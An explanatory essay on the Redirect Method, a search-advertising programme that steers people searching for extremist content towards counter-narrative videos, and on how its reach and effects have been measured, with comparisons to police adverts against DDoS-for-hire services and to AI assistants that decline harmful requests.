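# The Redirect Method as a model for steering users of AI assistants from harmful requests to safer resources

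## What was the Redirect Method, and why compare AI assistants with it?

The Redirect Method uses search adverts to lead people looking for extremist material towards content that counters it. Jigsaw, a technology unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, piloted it in early 2016 with two outside firms, focusing on the Islamic State (IS), the jihadist group that then held large parts of Iraq and Syria. People who typed one of the group's slogans into Google saw an advert above the ordinary results. They could ignore it or click through to a playlist of YouTube videos in which clerics, defectors and citizen journalists contradicted the group's claims.

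Some people ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude for dangerous things. An assistant can decline and offer something else, such as a safer answer or the number of a crisis line. Like the Redirect Method, this gives someone seeking something harmful a safer alternative, which they are free to ignore. The Redirect Method, which used advertising, is several years older. Its makers publicly explained their design choices and outsiders have evaluated it, so it is a reasonable place to look for lessons, provided the two cases are similar enough for those lessons to carry over.

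### The problem in 2015

IS captured Mosul, Iraq, in June 2014 and declared a caliphate the same month. Charlie Winter's *Documenting the Virtual 'Caliphate'* (2015), a study for the London think tank Quilliam, covers everything the group's official media outlets released over 30 days in the summer of 2015. Winter counted 1,146 items, about 38 a day, among them videos, photo essays, news bulletins and theological tracts. Over half depicted civilian life under the group, including trade, social events, wildlife, and law and order. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Communication Breakdown*, an analysis of more than 9,000 official items, found that output peaked that summer. VOA reported at the time that the media campaign had helped attract tens of thousands of fighters from more than 100 countries.

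The platforms responded mainly by removing content. Anthony House, a Google policy executive, described the system to British MPs in February 2016 (Home Affairs Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2016). Users flagged videos, and Google's staff took down the ones that broke the rules. They removed 14 million in 2014 for abuse of every kind, while people uploaded 400 hours of video every minute. Winter thought censorship was bound to fail because the group produced so much. At the same hearing, Nick Pickles of Twitter said the idea would remain even if a company deleted all the content.

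The other answer was the counter-narrative, a message made or chosen to undermine an extremist group's claims. The US State Department had promoted a series of such videos on YouTube in late 2013, called "Think Again, Turn Away". Winter was sceptical of counter-narratives too, because the efforts against IS were far smaller than the group's own and no single rebuttal could undo its appeal. Winter wanted campaigners to offer an alternative story instead of answering the group's propaganda piece by piece.

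Jigsaw's team started from a narrower complaint about distribution. Green (2018), Jigsaw's head of research, pointed out in the TED talk *How technology can fight extremism and online harassment* that many people had already posted good answers to the group online, some at risk to their lives, but they lacked the group's marketing skill and did not reach the people who most needed to hear them. The Christian Science Monitor's *How Google plans to fight extremism through search advertising* reported that House also told the MPs about a similar Google pilot, which would give anti-radicalisation organisations advertising grants so that their material appeared beside potentially damaging searches.

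### Interviews with people who had joined

Jigsaw, called Google Ideas until early 2016, worked with Moonshot CVE (short for "countering violent extremism"), a London start-up, and Quantum Communications of Beirut, as The Independent's *Google's battle to stop Isis from recruiting online* reported. Moonshot ran the English campaign and Quantum the Arabic one. The project lasted from August 2015 to March 2016, according to the Radicalisation Awareness Network's *The Redirect Method*, an entry in a European Union collection of prevention practices. The adverts ran for eight weeks, starting in January 2016.

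Green and Moonshot's co-founder Ross Frenett gave the fullest account of the design when they presented the pilot at a panel in Washington in September 2016. The Brookings Institution published the transcript as *Disrupting ISIS Recruitment Online* (2016). Green said the team first studied ISIS's recruiting themes with outside researchers, then talked to former members and supporters about why they had joined and how they had used the internet.

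Several of these conversations shaped what followed. A British girl, whom the authorities had taken off a plane at Heathrow when she was 13, told Green that she had expected an "Islamic Disney World". She had seen nothing of the beheadings because she had looked only at the material she liked. Another British girl, who tried to join the group at 16, had first heard of it on the BBC, which she distrusted so much that she believed the opposite of what it reported. In a makeshift prison in northern Iraq, Green asked a 23-year-old defector who had trained as a suicide bomber whether knowing the truth about the group would have kept him at home. He said that it would not have on the day he left, but that it probably would have six months earlier.

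Green concluded from the defector's answer that radicalisation is a process in which people go online to answer their questions, and that for a time an answer can still make a difference. The whole method is based on this theory, which relies on the recollections of people who had already turned away from the group or been stopped by the authorities. They may overestimate how open they were to other views.

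### Choosing the keywords

In 2015 many people searched Google for the group's name because it was in the news. The team wanted to reach only people with some sympathy for the group, so it looked for search terms that would separate them from those following the news. The list had more than 1,000 terms according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How Google aims to disrupt the Islamic State propaganda machine*, and 1,700 according to RSIS's *Targeted Advertising for CVE* (2016), a commentary from a Singapore research institute.

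The list included supporters' slogans, such as the Arabic phrase for "enduring and expanding". It also included the names of the group's own media outlets, such as al-Furqan and al-Hayat, on the reasoning that someone who distrusts the BBC will look for the group's original material. Other entries were names of buildings in provinces the group controlled and searches such as "Fatwa for jihad in Syria".

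Arabic made the sorting easier because a speaker who mentions the group has to choose between the derogatory "Daesh" and the respectful "al-Dawla" ("the State"). Green told the Brookings Institution audience that Arabs who had only partly given up the ideology still would not say "Daesh". Many earlier campaigns had built their material around that word, so they reached people who already disliked the group.

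A later campaign in the United States distinguished more finely between curiosity and intent. *The Turner Diaries* is a novel that white supremacists circulate as propaganda. The Washington Institute's *The Search for Extremism* explains that a search for the title alone triggered no advert, but a search for "Turner Diaries PDF" did, because it suggested that the person wanted to read the book. Inferring someone's state of mind from a keyword is still guesswork. A student writing an essay may want the PDF, and a reporter may want the latest release from al-Furqan. Green claimed only that such terms "might betray" a sympathetic mindset.

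Green stressed that the Redirect Method based its targeting on the search query rather than a profile of the person who typed it. The Government of Canada's *Federal support for innovative online initiative to prevent radicalization to violence* (2018) similarly states that the later Canadian version does not profile or track individuals.

### The adverts and the videos

The partners placed the adverts through AdWords, Google's ordinary advertising system, in which advertisers bid to appear beside the results for chosen search terms. They ran 95 adverts in 30 campaigns. The adverts were text on the results page, images on other websites, or short videos that played before YouTube videos.

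Accounts of the method use two advertising terms. An impression is one showing of an advert to one person. The click-through rate is the number of clicks divided by the number of impressions, so an advert with 200 impressions and 6 clicks has a rate of 3 per cent. Neither figure measures how many people read the advert or what those who clicked believed afterwards.

The adverts used questions from the interviews rather than arguing or scolding. These questions were about whether the group had religious authority, was winning its battles and could govern. One advert read "What is life like there?" Quantum's Arabic adverts imitated the look of the material people were searching for. Frenett explained at the panel that people thinking of joining would not click on an advert giving reasons not to, and that there would be no problem to begin with if they listened to finger-wagging elders. The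 opposite mistake was to make something that looked like recruitment. Under one video, a few viewers asked whether it was an advert for IS, until others told them to look at the rest of the playlist. Moonshot adjusted the wording throughout the campaign, copying the adverts that drew people in and dropping the rest.

An advert that hints at sympathetic material but leads to a rebuttal raises a concern about candour, since it works partly because the person does not immediately see what it is.

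The adverts led to playlists of 116 existing videos by more than 83 creators. The interviews had also guided the choice of speakers towards imams with standing on the subject, citizen journalists, and defectors. Many of the videos were unconnected to any campaign, and some were phone footage of daily life under the group. Green argued that a speaker with no agenda is hard to dismiss, and gave the example of a 19-year-old woman living in poverty who says on camera that the group's fighters should go back to God. Moonshot made only the adverts and some trailers, but Frenett said that arranging ten videos by ten strangers into a coherent sequence was surprisingly difficult.

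In a hypothetical case, a young man in Leeds types "life in al-Dawla" into Google on his phone. Moonshot has bid on "al-Dawla", a respectful name for ISIS, so Google places an advert reading "What is life like there?" above the ordinary results, which are unchanged. If he scrolls past the advert, nothing more happens. If he taps it, YouTube opens a playlist about living conditions, which starts with footage a resident shot on a phone, followed by a defector's story. Had he searched for a fatwa on fighting in Syria, the advert would have led to a playlist about religion.

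### Signal, message, destination

The Radicalisation Awareness Network entry divides the method into indicators of risk, the adverts they trigger, and the content the adverts lead to. Plainer names for these are the signal, the message and the destination. In the invented search, the signal is "life in al-Dawla", the message is the question in the advert, and the destination is the playlist. As the method spread, its users changed all three parts.

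In 2017, YouTube began displaying a playlist of videos debunking recruiters' claims when people searched the site for certain keywords, so no outside organisation had to buy an advert. The company also planned to cover languages other than English and to use machine learning to update the list of search terms.

The method came to use many more search keywords. In 2019 Moonshot and the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that combats antisemitism, ran it across the United States with 85,327 keywords for Islamist extremism and 17,134 for white supremacism. Moonshot's *Redirect Method Canada* (2021) describes a similar campaign in English, French and Arabic. Someone in Canada who searched for "Prepare for race war" might see the advert "Threats to your identity. Should you be worried?"

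Where the method sent people changed most. Moonshot and Jigsaw revised it in 2018 because people tend to leave when they click on one thing and get something quite different. The revised version tried to stay close to what the person had wanted. A search for neo-Nazi music could lead to other music, and counter-narratives came to include material that never mentions extremism. Other versions put people in touch with someone who could help instead of showing them a video. *New Models for Deploying Counterspeech* describes a "get-help" module on Facebook, built on the Redirect Method, that directed searches for white-supremacist and neo-Nazi terms to organisations that help people leave such movements. In Moonshot's *Countering Radicalization to Violence in Ontario and Quebec*, the adverts led to counselling services, and the audience included incels, members of an online subculture of men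 who resent women for their lack of sexual partners.

By 2022 Moonshot had used the method in more than 39 countries and 24 languages, and had expanded it to cover disinformation, gender-based violence, child sexual exploitation, human trafficking and organised crime. Canada extended its support for Moonshot's work with far-right and incel audiences to 30 November 2026, according to Public Safety Canada's *Grants and Contributions* (2025).

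The idea of leading users to a conversation dates back to the pilot. Frenett told the 2016 panel that Moonshot wanted to link videos to one-to-one messaging and then to in-person meetings, and that it was already using artificial intelligence to find people online to start such conversations with. RSIS described research at Jigsaw into AI that would hold the conversations itself, as a kind of online counsellor.

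An assistant's reply to a dangerous request has the same three parts. If a user writes about wanting to die and, a few lines later, asks which cleaning products give off a poisonous gas when mixed, the request and the earlier lines are the signal. The assistant's refusal and offer of help are the message. The destination may be a crisis line or further help within the same chat. The pilot was gentler in one respect, because Google left the search results in place beneath the advert. A person who ignored the advert could still open what they had searched for, whereas an assistant that declines also withholds the information requested.

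## What did the Redirect Method achieve, and how was that measured?

Almost everything known about the results of the Redirect Method comes from Google's counts of how often its adverts are shown and clicked, and YouTube's counts of how long people watch. People searching for extremist material click on the adverts about as often as people click on search adverts in general, and those who click watch for about a minute on average. These counts do not measure whether anyone's views changed.

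### The eight-week pilot

Green presented the results at the Brookings Institution panel in September 2016. In eight weeks, the campaign had "reached" 320,000 people who were looking for IS material in Arabic or English. They watched more than half a million minutes of the chosen videos, or about 1.6 minutes per person reached.

Frenett added that some adverts had click-through rates above 10 per cent and others below 1 per cent. Adverts did badly if they were dull, religious or obviously against IS, or if they lacked active verbs. The most successful ones looked almost like real IS material, so a person might click expecting "some good ISIS content". Click-through rate is therefore an awkward measure of success, because a high rate may mean that an advert addressed people's doubts, or only that people did not recognise its purpose.

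Watch time is ambiguous too. Frenett said that people who gave a video a thumbs down still tended to finish it and go on to the next one. He took this as evidence that hostile people will engage if someone approaches them in the right way, though he also said that some people watch material they dislike for the sake of hating it.

Green acknowledged that the main gap was the team's inability to measure "the delta between people who wanted to go and who ended up going". The team had learned that it could find its audience, that the audience would engage, and that videos they would watch already existed.

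Richard Stengel, then the US under secretary of state for public diplomacy, told the panel that a congressman had once asked him how many young men he had stopped from going to Iraq and Syria that day. Stengel thought the question was absurd but also the right one to ask. His closest answer was a Defense Department estimate that the flow of foreign fighters had fallen by 80 or 90 per cent. But he also said that IS had lost 40 per cent of its territory in Iraq, that the platforms had become far more aggressive about its supporters' accounts, and that its spokesman had told followers to stay at home and attack there. With so many possible causes, the fall in numbers doesn't show what effect an eight-week advertising campaign had.

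Frenett was more optimistic about measurement. He called it "frankly absurd" to think that nobody could measure changes in online behaviour, and said that a second phase in North America would measure them. Moonshot would compare people the campaign had targeted with a similar group it had not, and see whether the targeted group was consuming less pro-IS material than a year earlier. The later figures from North America were again clicks and minutes.

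### Did 320,000 people see an advert, or click on one?

In advertising, "reach" usually means the number of people who saw an advert. Green's statement can be read that way, and so can The Christian Science Monitor's report that the campaign reached more than 320,000 people who had searched for one of its keywords. Others read the number differently. The panel's moderator, William McCants, asked Green why these 320,000 people had clicked, and Green did not correct him but explained what makes people click on adverts. RSIS wrote that the 320,000 were "drawn to the videos". New Tactics in Human Rights, an online collection of methods for activists, described the total as nearly 58,000 English users and 263,000 Arabic users who had clicked.

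If 320,000 people saw one advert each and 3 per cent of them clicked, fewer than 10,000 people visited the playlists.

The watching time suggests that the 320,000 figure counts people who clicked on an advert. If it counted everyone who saw one, then even if as many as one in ten clicked, those 32,000 people would have had to watch for almost 16 minutes each to reach half a million minutes. At a click-through rate of 3 per cent, they would have had to watch for 52 minutes each. If all 320,000 clicked, the average is 1.6 minutes, which is much closer to the roughly one minute that people who clicked watched in later American campaigns.

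Roughly 320,000 people probably clicked through to the playlists, although neither Green nor Frenett said so explicitly. One reason to doubt this is that a six-month campaign across the whole United States in 2019 produced fewer than 5,000 clicks. But about four-fifths of the pilot's audience used Arabic, and its adverts also ran on other websites and before YouTube videos, so it had far more places to reach people. If so many people did click, many more must have seen the adverts. At an average click-through rate of 5 per cent, for example, Google would have shown the adverts 6.4 million times.

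### RAND's study and the average advert

Todd Helmus and Kurt Klein of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published an outside evaluation in 2018. Their case study was the American version of the programme, which had separate adverts for people searching for violent jihadist and far-right material. Two of the programme's video playlists, "The Truth About Jihad" and "Fight for Your Culture?", had titles that did not reveal which side the videos took.

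Chicago Policy Review's *Can Online Ads Help Prevent Violent Extremism?* reports click-through rates of 3.2 per cent for the jihadist searches and 2.2 per cent for the far-right ones. Helmus and Klein compared these with an average of 3.2 per cent for advertising campaigns, according to the marketing firm WordStream. The article also reports that people who clicked watched for an average of 10 to 59 seconds, depending on the playlist, and ten seconds is hardly enough to hear the start of a defector's story.

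Helmus and Klein concluded that the programme could show alternative material to people searching for extremist content. They did not assess how the videos affected viewers' attitudes or behaviour. They thought measuring this would be particularly hard with an audience that might be highly radical, and suggested asking former extremists to help judge how such people would respond, or analysing viewers' comments.

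They also suggested adding a phone number or a "learn more" link to the adverts and videos, so that people could contact a counsellor and the organisers could learn which videos led anyone to act. They proposed comparing what people posted online before and after they clicked, to see whether extremist comments became rarer or milder.

Axios' *'Redirecting' extremists away from radical content* reported on a five-month campaign that Moonshot ran with Jigsaw and the Gen Next Foundation, a philanthropic organisation, aimed at would-be white nationalists and IS sympathisers. By Moonshot's own figures, the campaign redirected 1,300 people in 56,000 attempts, which Axios described as 20 per cent more effective than the average Google search advert.

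If an "attempt" was one showing of an advert, the click-through rate was 2.3 per cent. For that to be 20 per cent better than average, the average must be about 1.9 per cent. RAND used an average of 3.2 per cent, which would make the same result more than a quarter worse. Moonshot's claim and RAND's finding therefore differ mainly because they use different averages for comparison. They may describe the same campaign, since RAND's two rates combine to give 2.3 per cent if about one showing in eight went to a jihadist search and the rest to far-right ones.

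The same problem affects the best-known claim about the pilot. RSIS reported that people clicked on the pilot's adverts three times as often as on typical ones, and New Tactics in Human Rights put it at three to four times. Neither gave the typical rate. If it was 1.9 per cent, three times that is a little under 6 per cent, which is plausible given the range Frenett described. If it was 3.2 per cent, the result is almost 10 per cent, which would put the pilot's average advert close to its best ones.

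The average advert is also a doubtful comparison. Someone who searches for running shoes and clicks on an advert for them is getting what they wanted, whereas someone who searches for IS propaganda and clicks on one of Moonshot's adverts is not. Matching the commercial rate might therefore be an achievement, or it might only reflect how closely the advert resembled what the person was looking for. The Radicalisation Awareness Network entry on the method calls comparison with industry standards "possible but problematic" because the goals differ so much.

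Axios wrote that the strategy "worked on" 1,300 people, which treats the click as the result, but acknowledged later in the same article that redirecting someone once does not mean they will stop looking for extremist material. Moonshot also tried adverts for mental health services in this campaign and compared the clicks with those of a control group, but this measured interest in the adverts, not what happened afterwards.

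### The 2019 campaign

From May to November 2019, Moonshot and the Anti-Defamation League (ADL) ran a campaign covering all 3,142 counties and county-equivalents in the United States. Google showed the adverts more than 200,000 times. The adverts about white supremacism drew more than 4,000 clicks and 5,509 minutes of video viewing, while those about Islamist extremism drew more than 500 clicks and 534 minutes. Ryan Greer of the ADL and Moonshot's Vidhya Ramalingam presented these results at the Washington Institute.

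ADL's *"Redirect Method" Yields Valuable Insights for Countering Online Extremism* gives more exact figures for the white supremacist searches. Google showed those adverts 179,684 times and people clicked on them 4,295 times. The click rate of 2.4 per cent is close to RAND's figure for the far right.

| Campaign | Times shown | Clicks | Click-through rate | Average watching time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
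| Pilot, 2016 | — | probably about 320,000 | under 1% to over 10%, depending on the advert | about 1.6 minutes per person |
| US, jihadist searches (RAND) | — | — | 3.2% | 10 to 59 seconds, depending on the playlist |
| US, far-right searches (RAND) | — | — | 2.2% | 10 to 59 seconds, depending on the playlist |
| US, both kinds (Axios) | 56,000 | 1,300 | 2.3% | — |
| US 2019, white supremacist searches | 179,684 | 4,295 | 2.4% | about 77 seconds per click |
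| US 2019, Islamist searches | — | over 500 | — | about a minute per click |

The campaign was small for a country the size of the United States. In six months, it drew about one and a half clicks per county and about 100 hours of viewing in total. The Islamist part had five times as many keywords as the white supremacist part but got about an eighth of the clicks, so a long keyword list does not guarantee a large audience.

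Greer and Ramalingam considered the watching time valuable in itself, because people could have spent those minutes on extremist content instead. But the adverts left the search results in place, so someone could watch a minute of a former neo-Nazi's story, then go back and open the link they had wanted. Moonshot would have needed to see what people did next to know whether the videos replaced extremist material or only came before it. Greer and Ramalingam acknowledged that they did not know how the videos had affected viewers, who might have been "hate watching" or might have doubted the propaganda only briefly.

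They cited the campaign's results after the mass shooting in El Paso, Texas, on 3 August 2019 as a sign of the programme's promise. The gunman had published a white nationalist manifesto just before the attack. Impressions for white supremacist searches rose by 104 per cent across the campaign and by 192 per cent in El Paso itself. Clicks rose by 59 per cent, and watch time rose by 224 per cent for a playlist that countered the idea of fighting for white heritage. The ADL thought that the programme might have reduced the gunman's influence somewhat.

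Impressions rose because more people were searching, which the programme did not cause. Clicks rose more slowly than impressions, so the click-through rate fell by about a fifth. Perhaps many of the new searchers were reporters or people shocked by the news, or perhaps they were more committed than the usual audience and less willing to click. The playlist figure covers only one playlist, and it does not show what Greer and Ramalingam suggested, that interest in the rebuttals grew faster than interest in the propaganda. The episode does show that search adverts can reach people as soon as interest surges, since the adverts appear whenever people search.

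Later publicity was more strongly worded. ADL (2021) announced that Moonshot had "safeguarded" more than 34,000 searches around the 2020 US election, but a count of searches does not show that the campaign protected anyone. The campaign later drew criticism for one of its videos.

### Checking YouTube's version

YouTube added the method to its search page in July 2017 and planned to judge its success by how much people engaged with the videos. The Counter Extremism Project (CEP), a campaign group that wants platforms to remove all terrorist content, asked whether people searching for extremist material would come across the videos at all.

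CEP's staff ran six searches in April 2018. Four used terms that the Redirect Method's published guide lists as signs of sympathy for IS, namely "Islamic State" and "remaining and expanding" (another translation of the slogan "enduring and expanding"), each in Arabic script and in Latin letters. The other two used terms CEP chose itself, the Arabic words for "mujahideen" and "martyrdom". According to CBS News' *YouTube's efforts to combat extremist videos falling short, researchers say*, the staff reviewed 710 videos and found 53 with extremist content and 15 that argued against it. YouTube did not respond to CBS News' request for comment.

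The Counter Extremism Project (CEP) repeated the exercise in August and describes its method in *OK Google, Show Me Extremism* (2018). Staff reviewed the first 100 results for each of the six search terms, or all of them if there were fewer. They then searched for "Islamic State" in Arabic twice more, once for videos from the past week and once with the most viewed videos first. Of 649 videos, 36 were extremist and 9 were counter-narratives. CEP concluded that someone searching for extremist material was four times as likely to encounter it as to encounter a rebuttal.

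That conclusion looks less damning because the four-to-one ratio comes mostly from two search terms that the Redirect Method's guide did not list as targets. In the six basic searches, those two terms, "mujahideen" and "martyrdom", produced 24 extremist videos and no counter-narratives. The other four terms, which came from the guide, produced seven of each.

That is still a weakness, because a method based on keywords misses anyone who uses a different word, and these two obvious words led to more extremist material than any of the others. Coverage was also uneven within the guide's own list. Six of the seven counter-narratives appeared under "Islamic State" in Arabic script and one under the slogan in Arabic script. Neither of the versions in Latin letters produced any.

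CEP's figures may understate what YouTube was doing. At launch, YouTube said it had yet to extend the feature beyond English, and all six terms were Arabic. The feature also displayed a playlist, whereas CEP counted individual videos in the results and did not explain how it would have treated a playlist.

The changes between April and August do not prove much either. Counter Extremism Project's *CEP Analysis Finds YouTube Users 4x More Likely to Find Extremist Content* presented the drop from 15 counter-narrative videos to 9 as a sign that Google had not improved the programme. But the number of extremist videos also dropped, from 53 to 36, and a difference of six counter-narrative videos could easily be chance in a sample of this size.

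The Counter Extremism Project (CEP) also doubted that the videos would persuade anyone who found them. It pointed out that people looking for a particular video easily ignore everything else. CEP's *Google's Redirect Program* describes a counter-narrative video with about 80 comments, almost all of them pro-IS. Several viewers pointed out the US State Department logo on the account that had posted it. IS supporters also used the messaging app Telegram to share direct links to unlisted YouTube videos. Those videos do not appear in YouTube's search, so neither an advert nor a playlist beside the search results would reach the people watching them.

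The audits counted videos rather than people, so they did not measure the effect on viewers. They are useful because they tested whether the safer material actually appeared. Advertising figures cannot show this, because they leave out people whose searches do not trigger an advert.

### What clicks and minutes can show

Advertising figures are good evidence about the early steps of a redirection. An impression shows that someone searched for one of the chosen terms and Google displayed the advert. A click shows that the wording interested that person, and watching time shows roughly how long the interest lasted. The figures also show where and when demand is rising.

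The videos could only have affected people who clicked through to them. In the white supremacist part of the 2019 campaign, fewer than 3 per cent of impressions led to a click, and the people who clicked watched for little more than a minute on average.

The figures do not separate sympathisers from people who were just curious. They also do not show what people would have done without the advert; measuring that would require a control group. Comparing people who clicked with those who did not would be misleading, because those who clicked may already have had doubts about the extremist group.

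Violence is even harder to measure because it is so rare. Suppose that one in every thousand people who clicked in 2019, or about five people, would have committed an attack if they hadn't seen the videos. Dissuading one of them would have been a considerable success, but nobody could have detected it by counting attacks in a country of over 300 million people. Evaluators need an outcome that happens earlier and more often than violence, such as what people search for after clicking, a change in attitudes, or contact with an organisation that helps people leave extremist groups.

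*Measuring Up* (2018), a United States Institute of Peace guide to assessing work against violent extremism, similarly says that measuring changes in behaviour indicates impact more directly but is harder to do. Most of its examples of such measurement come from online activity.

Evaluators have relied on clicks partly because of cost. According to the Radicalisation Awareness Network entry, most of the data come free from the advertising platform and the site that hosts the videos, whereas tracking people from page to page can be expensive. Moonshot evaluates every deployment itself, using measures such as clicks, watching time, the number of different users and how many leave a page immediately. The entry calls this a "rigorous evaluation of the campaign's impact", which is too strong because none of these measures records what people think or do after leaving.

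The method's evaluators have not always been independent. When Facebook tested its own redirect programme, it hired Moonshot to evaluate the pilot, according to Moonshot's *Facebook Redirect Programme*. Moonshot knew the method better than almost anyone, but it also had an interest in the method's reputation. The evaluation covered the choice of keywords, how people moved from Facebook to the partner organisations' pages, and whether the pilot could count as a proof of concept.

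### How other campaigns compare

These weaknesses are common in this field. For *A systematic integrative review of counter-messaging communication campaigns targeting terrorism*, Treacy, Reed and Glazzard (2024) searched nine databases and the websites of 62 organisations for every public evaluation of a real-world counter-extremist campaign, leaving out messages written only for an experiment. They found 30 evaluations of 25 campaigns, all published between 2013 and 2023 and mostly about Islamist or jihadist extremism.

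Only three of the 30 directly measured attitudes to extremism or extremist groups, and none of these found a clear improvement:

- Aldrich (2014) studied radio programmes funded by the US government. The results were better for peace and tolerance and for civic engagement, but there was no significant difference in opposition to al-Qaeda.
- Bilali (2022) tested a drama in a controlled trial. It slightly reduced people's willingness to justify violence but made no difference to their attitudes to extremism. This was the only one of the three that also measured attitudes beforehand.
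- Bélanger and colleagues (2023) found that some outcomes improved and others got worse. People who received the campaign's messages agreed with them more than the control group did, but this agreement had no significant link with the outcomes related to extremism.

The last result matters most for the Redirect Method. Agreeing with a message is a much stronger response than clicking on an advert for it, and in this study even agreement was not associated with less extreme views.

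Treacy and colleagues also give an example of how evaluators can claim too much from advertising figures. A campaign against IS evaluated in 2020 reached 118,559 people, who watched for an average of 10.5 seconds. Comments supporting IS dominated in some areas, and nobody contacted the campaign directly. The evaluators still judged it effective because it had engaged its target audience better than the general population. Treacy and colleagues rated the evaluation as low quality and its conclusion as partly overstated.

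Several of the other campaigns appeared to reach people who already opposed extremist violence. The Redirect Method was designed to avoid this by choosing people based on their searches. Alastair Reed, one of the review's three authors, returned to the subject with Jack Springett-Gilling and Ellie Rogers in *Where next for online P/CVE?* (2026), published by VOX-Pol, a research network on online extremism. They credit redirection with addressing a central problem of earlier campaigns, which was reaching people while they are looking for extremist material. They find its impact "much harder to establish", because many early campaigns relied mainly on advertising figures.

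They are more confident about digital media literacy, or teaching people to recognise manipulative content. A forthcoming analysis by Springett-Gilling of 113 independent studies, with 113,865 participants, finds clear evidence that it works. Most of that research comes from outside counter-extremism, and it is easier to do because a researcher can teach one group of students, leave another group alone and test both. People who search for IS propaganda in private are much harder to recruit or to follow afterwards.

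## Do messages shown at the moment of a harmful search change behaviour?

People who search for propaganda in private are hard to track, but researchers can measure some other harmful behaviour without recruiting participants. Sensors detect attacks on websites, a pornography site logs its own searches, and posts on a social network are public. Evaluators of programmes in these areas could therefore observe what people did, whereas the Redirect Method's evaluators mostly had ad clicks and minutes of video watched.

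The evidence is mixed. Police adverts in six European countries had no consistent effect on cyberattacks. Searches for sexual images of children on Pornhub in the UK became rarer while the site was showing warnings, but the study had no control group. The clearest result comes from a randomised trial in Nigeria, where a video campaign reduced hateful posts by a few per cent. However, the video appeared in people's feeds regardless of what they searched for.

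### Police adverts against paid cyberattacks

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website or server with so much traffic that its real users cannot get through. People without the skill to launch one can hire a service called a "booter" or "stresser". The customers are often young video game players, and police worry that some will go on to more serious crime.

In 2018 the UK's National Crime Agency (NCA) began buying Google adverts that appeared on searches such as "how do I DDoS", "booter services" and "is hacking wrong". The adverts led to a page explaining what the attacks are, what happens to victims and perpetrators, and how to use the same interests legally in cyber security. The NCA used the same mechanism as the Redirect Method, but its message openly warned people about the law.

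Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023), in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, report that the adverts had about 12,700 impressions and 517 clicks in January 2018, a click-through rate of 4.1 per cent. In just over two weeks of 2020, they had 5.32 million impressions and 57,000 clicks, a rate of 1.1 per cent.

In a 2019 study of police action against booters, Ben Collier and colleagues examined the attacks themselves. They concluded that the adverts had brought "a clear and lasting reduction" in attacks. Elsewhere in the paper, they wrote more cautiously that the campaign may have put off new customers and so stopped demand from rising for seven or eight months.

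The main weakness is that, as Moneva and Leukfeldt point out, NCA officers were also visiting potential offenders at home to warn them and inviting them to workshops at the time. A home visit from the police is likely to make a stronger impression than a line of text on Google, and the study cannot separate their effects.

### Comparing countries with and without the adverts

The Dutch police ran similar adverts in 2021 and then coordinated a campaign across six countries. Moneva and Leukfeldt evaluated seven campaigns, counting each country separately. Two ran in the Netherlands in 2021, and the other five ran in Denmark, Finland, Norway, Portugal and Sweden from December 2021 to March 2022.

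Moneva and Leukfeldt used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in attacks in places that had the adverts with the change in places that did not. A before-and-after comparison alone would be misleading, because the number of attacks also rises and falls with holidays, police raids on booters and other things. Suppose that Denmark has 1,000 attacks a week before the adverts and 700 during them, while similar countries without adverts go from 1,000 to 800. Denmark would then be expected to have had 800 without the adverts, so their estimated effect is 100 fewer attacks a week, a reduction of 12.5 per cent.

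The method is valid only if, without the adverts, Denmark would have followed the same path as the other countries. Researchers cannot observe this, so they can only check whether the countries followed similar trends beforehand. Some did not, and Moneva and Leukfeldt dropped them, which left three or four comparison countries for each campaign.

The attack data came from about 100 sensors run by the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre. The sensors imitate the servers that attackers use to bounce traffic at their victims, so they record attacks as they happen. The final dataset covered just over two million attacks on twelve countries.

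| Campaign | Estimated change in attacks | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, early 2021 | up 6% | no |
| Netherlands, autumn 2021 | up 30% | yes |
| Denmark | down 27% | no |
| Finland | up 14% | no |
| Norway | down 7% | no |
| Portugal | down 36% | yes |
| Sweden | up 3% | no |

Four of the estimates are increases and three are decreases. The only two significant ones are a decrease in attacks in Portugal and an increase in the Netherlands. Both come from the same method, so it would be inconsistent to accept the Portuguese result and dismiss the Dutch one just because it is hard to see why a police advert would cause more attacks. The Portuguese result is also shaky, because a second analysis, which compared each week of the campaign with the week before the campaign began, mostly showed increases. Moneva and Leukfeldt attribute this to an unusually quiet reference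 week.

They called the evidence inconclusive. The estimates are very imprecise. For Denmark, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from the published standard error, runs from a fall of about half to a rise of about 12 per cent, so the results do not rule out a useful effect.

The data would also understate any effect, because the sensors record which country an attack hits, while the adverts reach people in the country where they search. In the records of one booter, 731 of 1,521 attacks on the Netherlands, or 48 per cent, came from inside the country. If that is typical, adverts that stopped a tenth of attacks launched by people in the Netherlands would reduce attacks on Dutch targets by only about 5 per cent, which this study could not have detected. Google also shut down Norway's campaign early for allegedly breaking the company's rules against "circumventing systems".

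Perhaps the British result was different because the home visits had most of the effect. The adverts' wording may also have mattered, since the NCA's were all about deterrence, whereas the later campaigns mixed deterrence with other messages. Moneva and Leukfeldt add that a finding that does not hold up in later data from the same source may not have been sound. Their seven comparisons are better evidence than a single country's trend, so a police force should not promise that its adverts will reduce attacks.

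### Which wording gets clicks?

The first Dutch campaign also tested four advert texts over 14 weeks. Google showed them 71,475 times and people clicked 4,457 times, a rate of 6.2 per cent. A deterrent advert said that DDoS attacks are illegal under the Dutch criminal code. A social advert said "DDoS ruins it for everyone" and asked readers whether they wanted their friends to be unable to play because of a prank. The social messages drew the most engagement.

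Moneva and Leukfeldt warn that the most engaging advert is not necessarily the one that changes behaviour. Clicks are a particularly poor test of a deterrent, because a teenager who reads that an attack is a crime, gets nervous and closes the tab has done what the police wanted but is recorded only as an impression without a click. The Dutch police applied what they had learned to later campaigns, but the effect of those campaigns on attacks was no clearer.

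Experiments with warnings at the point of access have had mixed results too. Moneva and Leukfeldt cite several that showed warning banners to intruders on decoy computers. The banners did not reduce the number of break-ins, but in some experiments the intruders left sooner. In a 2021 experiment by Jeremy Prichard and colleagues, some warnings halved visits to a website offering "barely legal" pornography. The site's would-be visitors may have been easier to deter than hackers, who are used to hiding their identity and may see little risk of being caught.

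### The reThink chatbot

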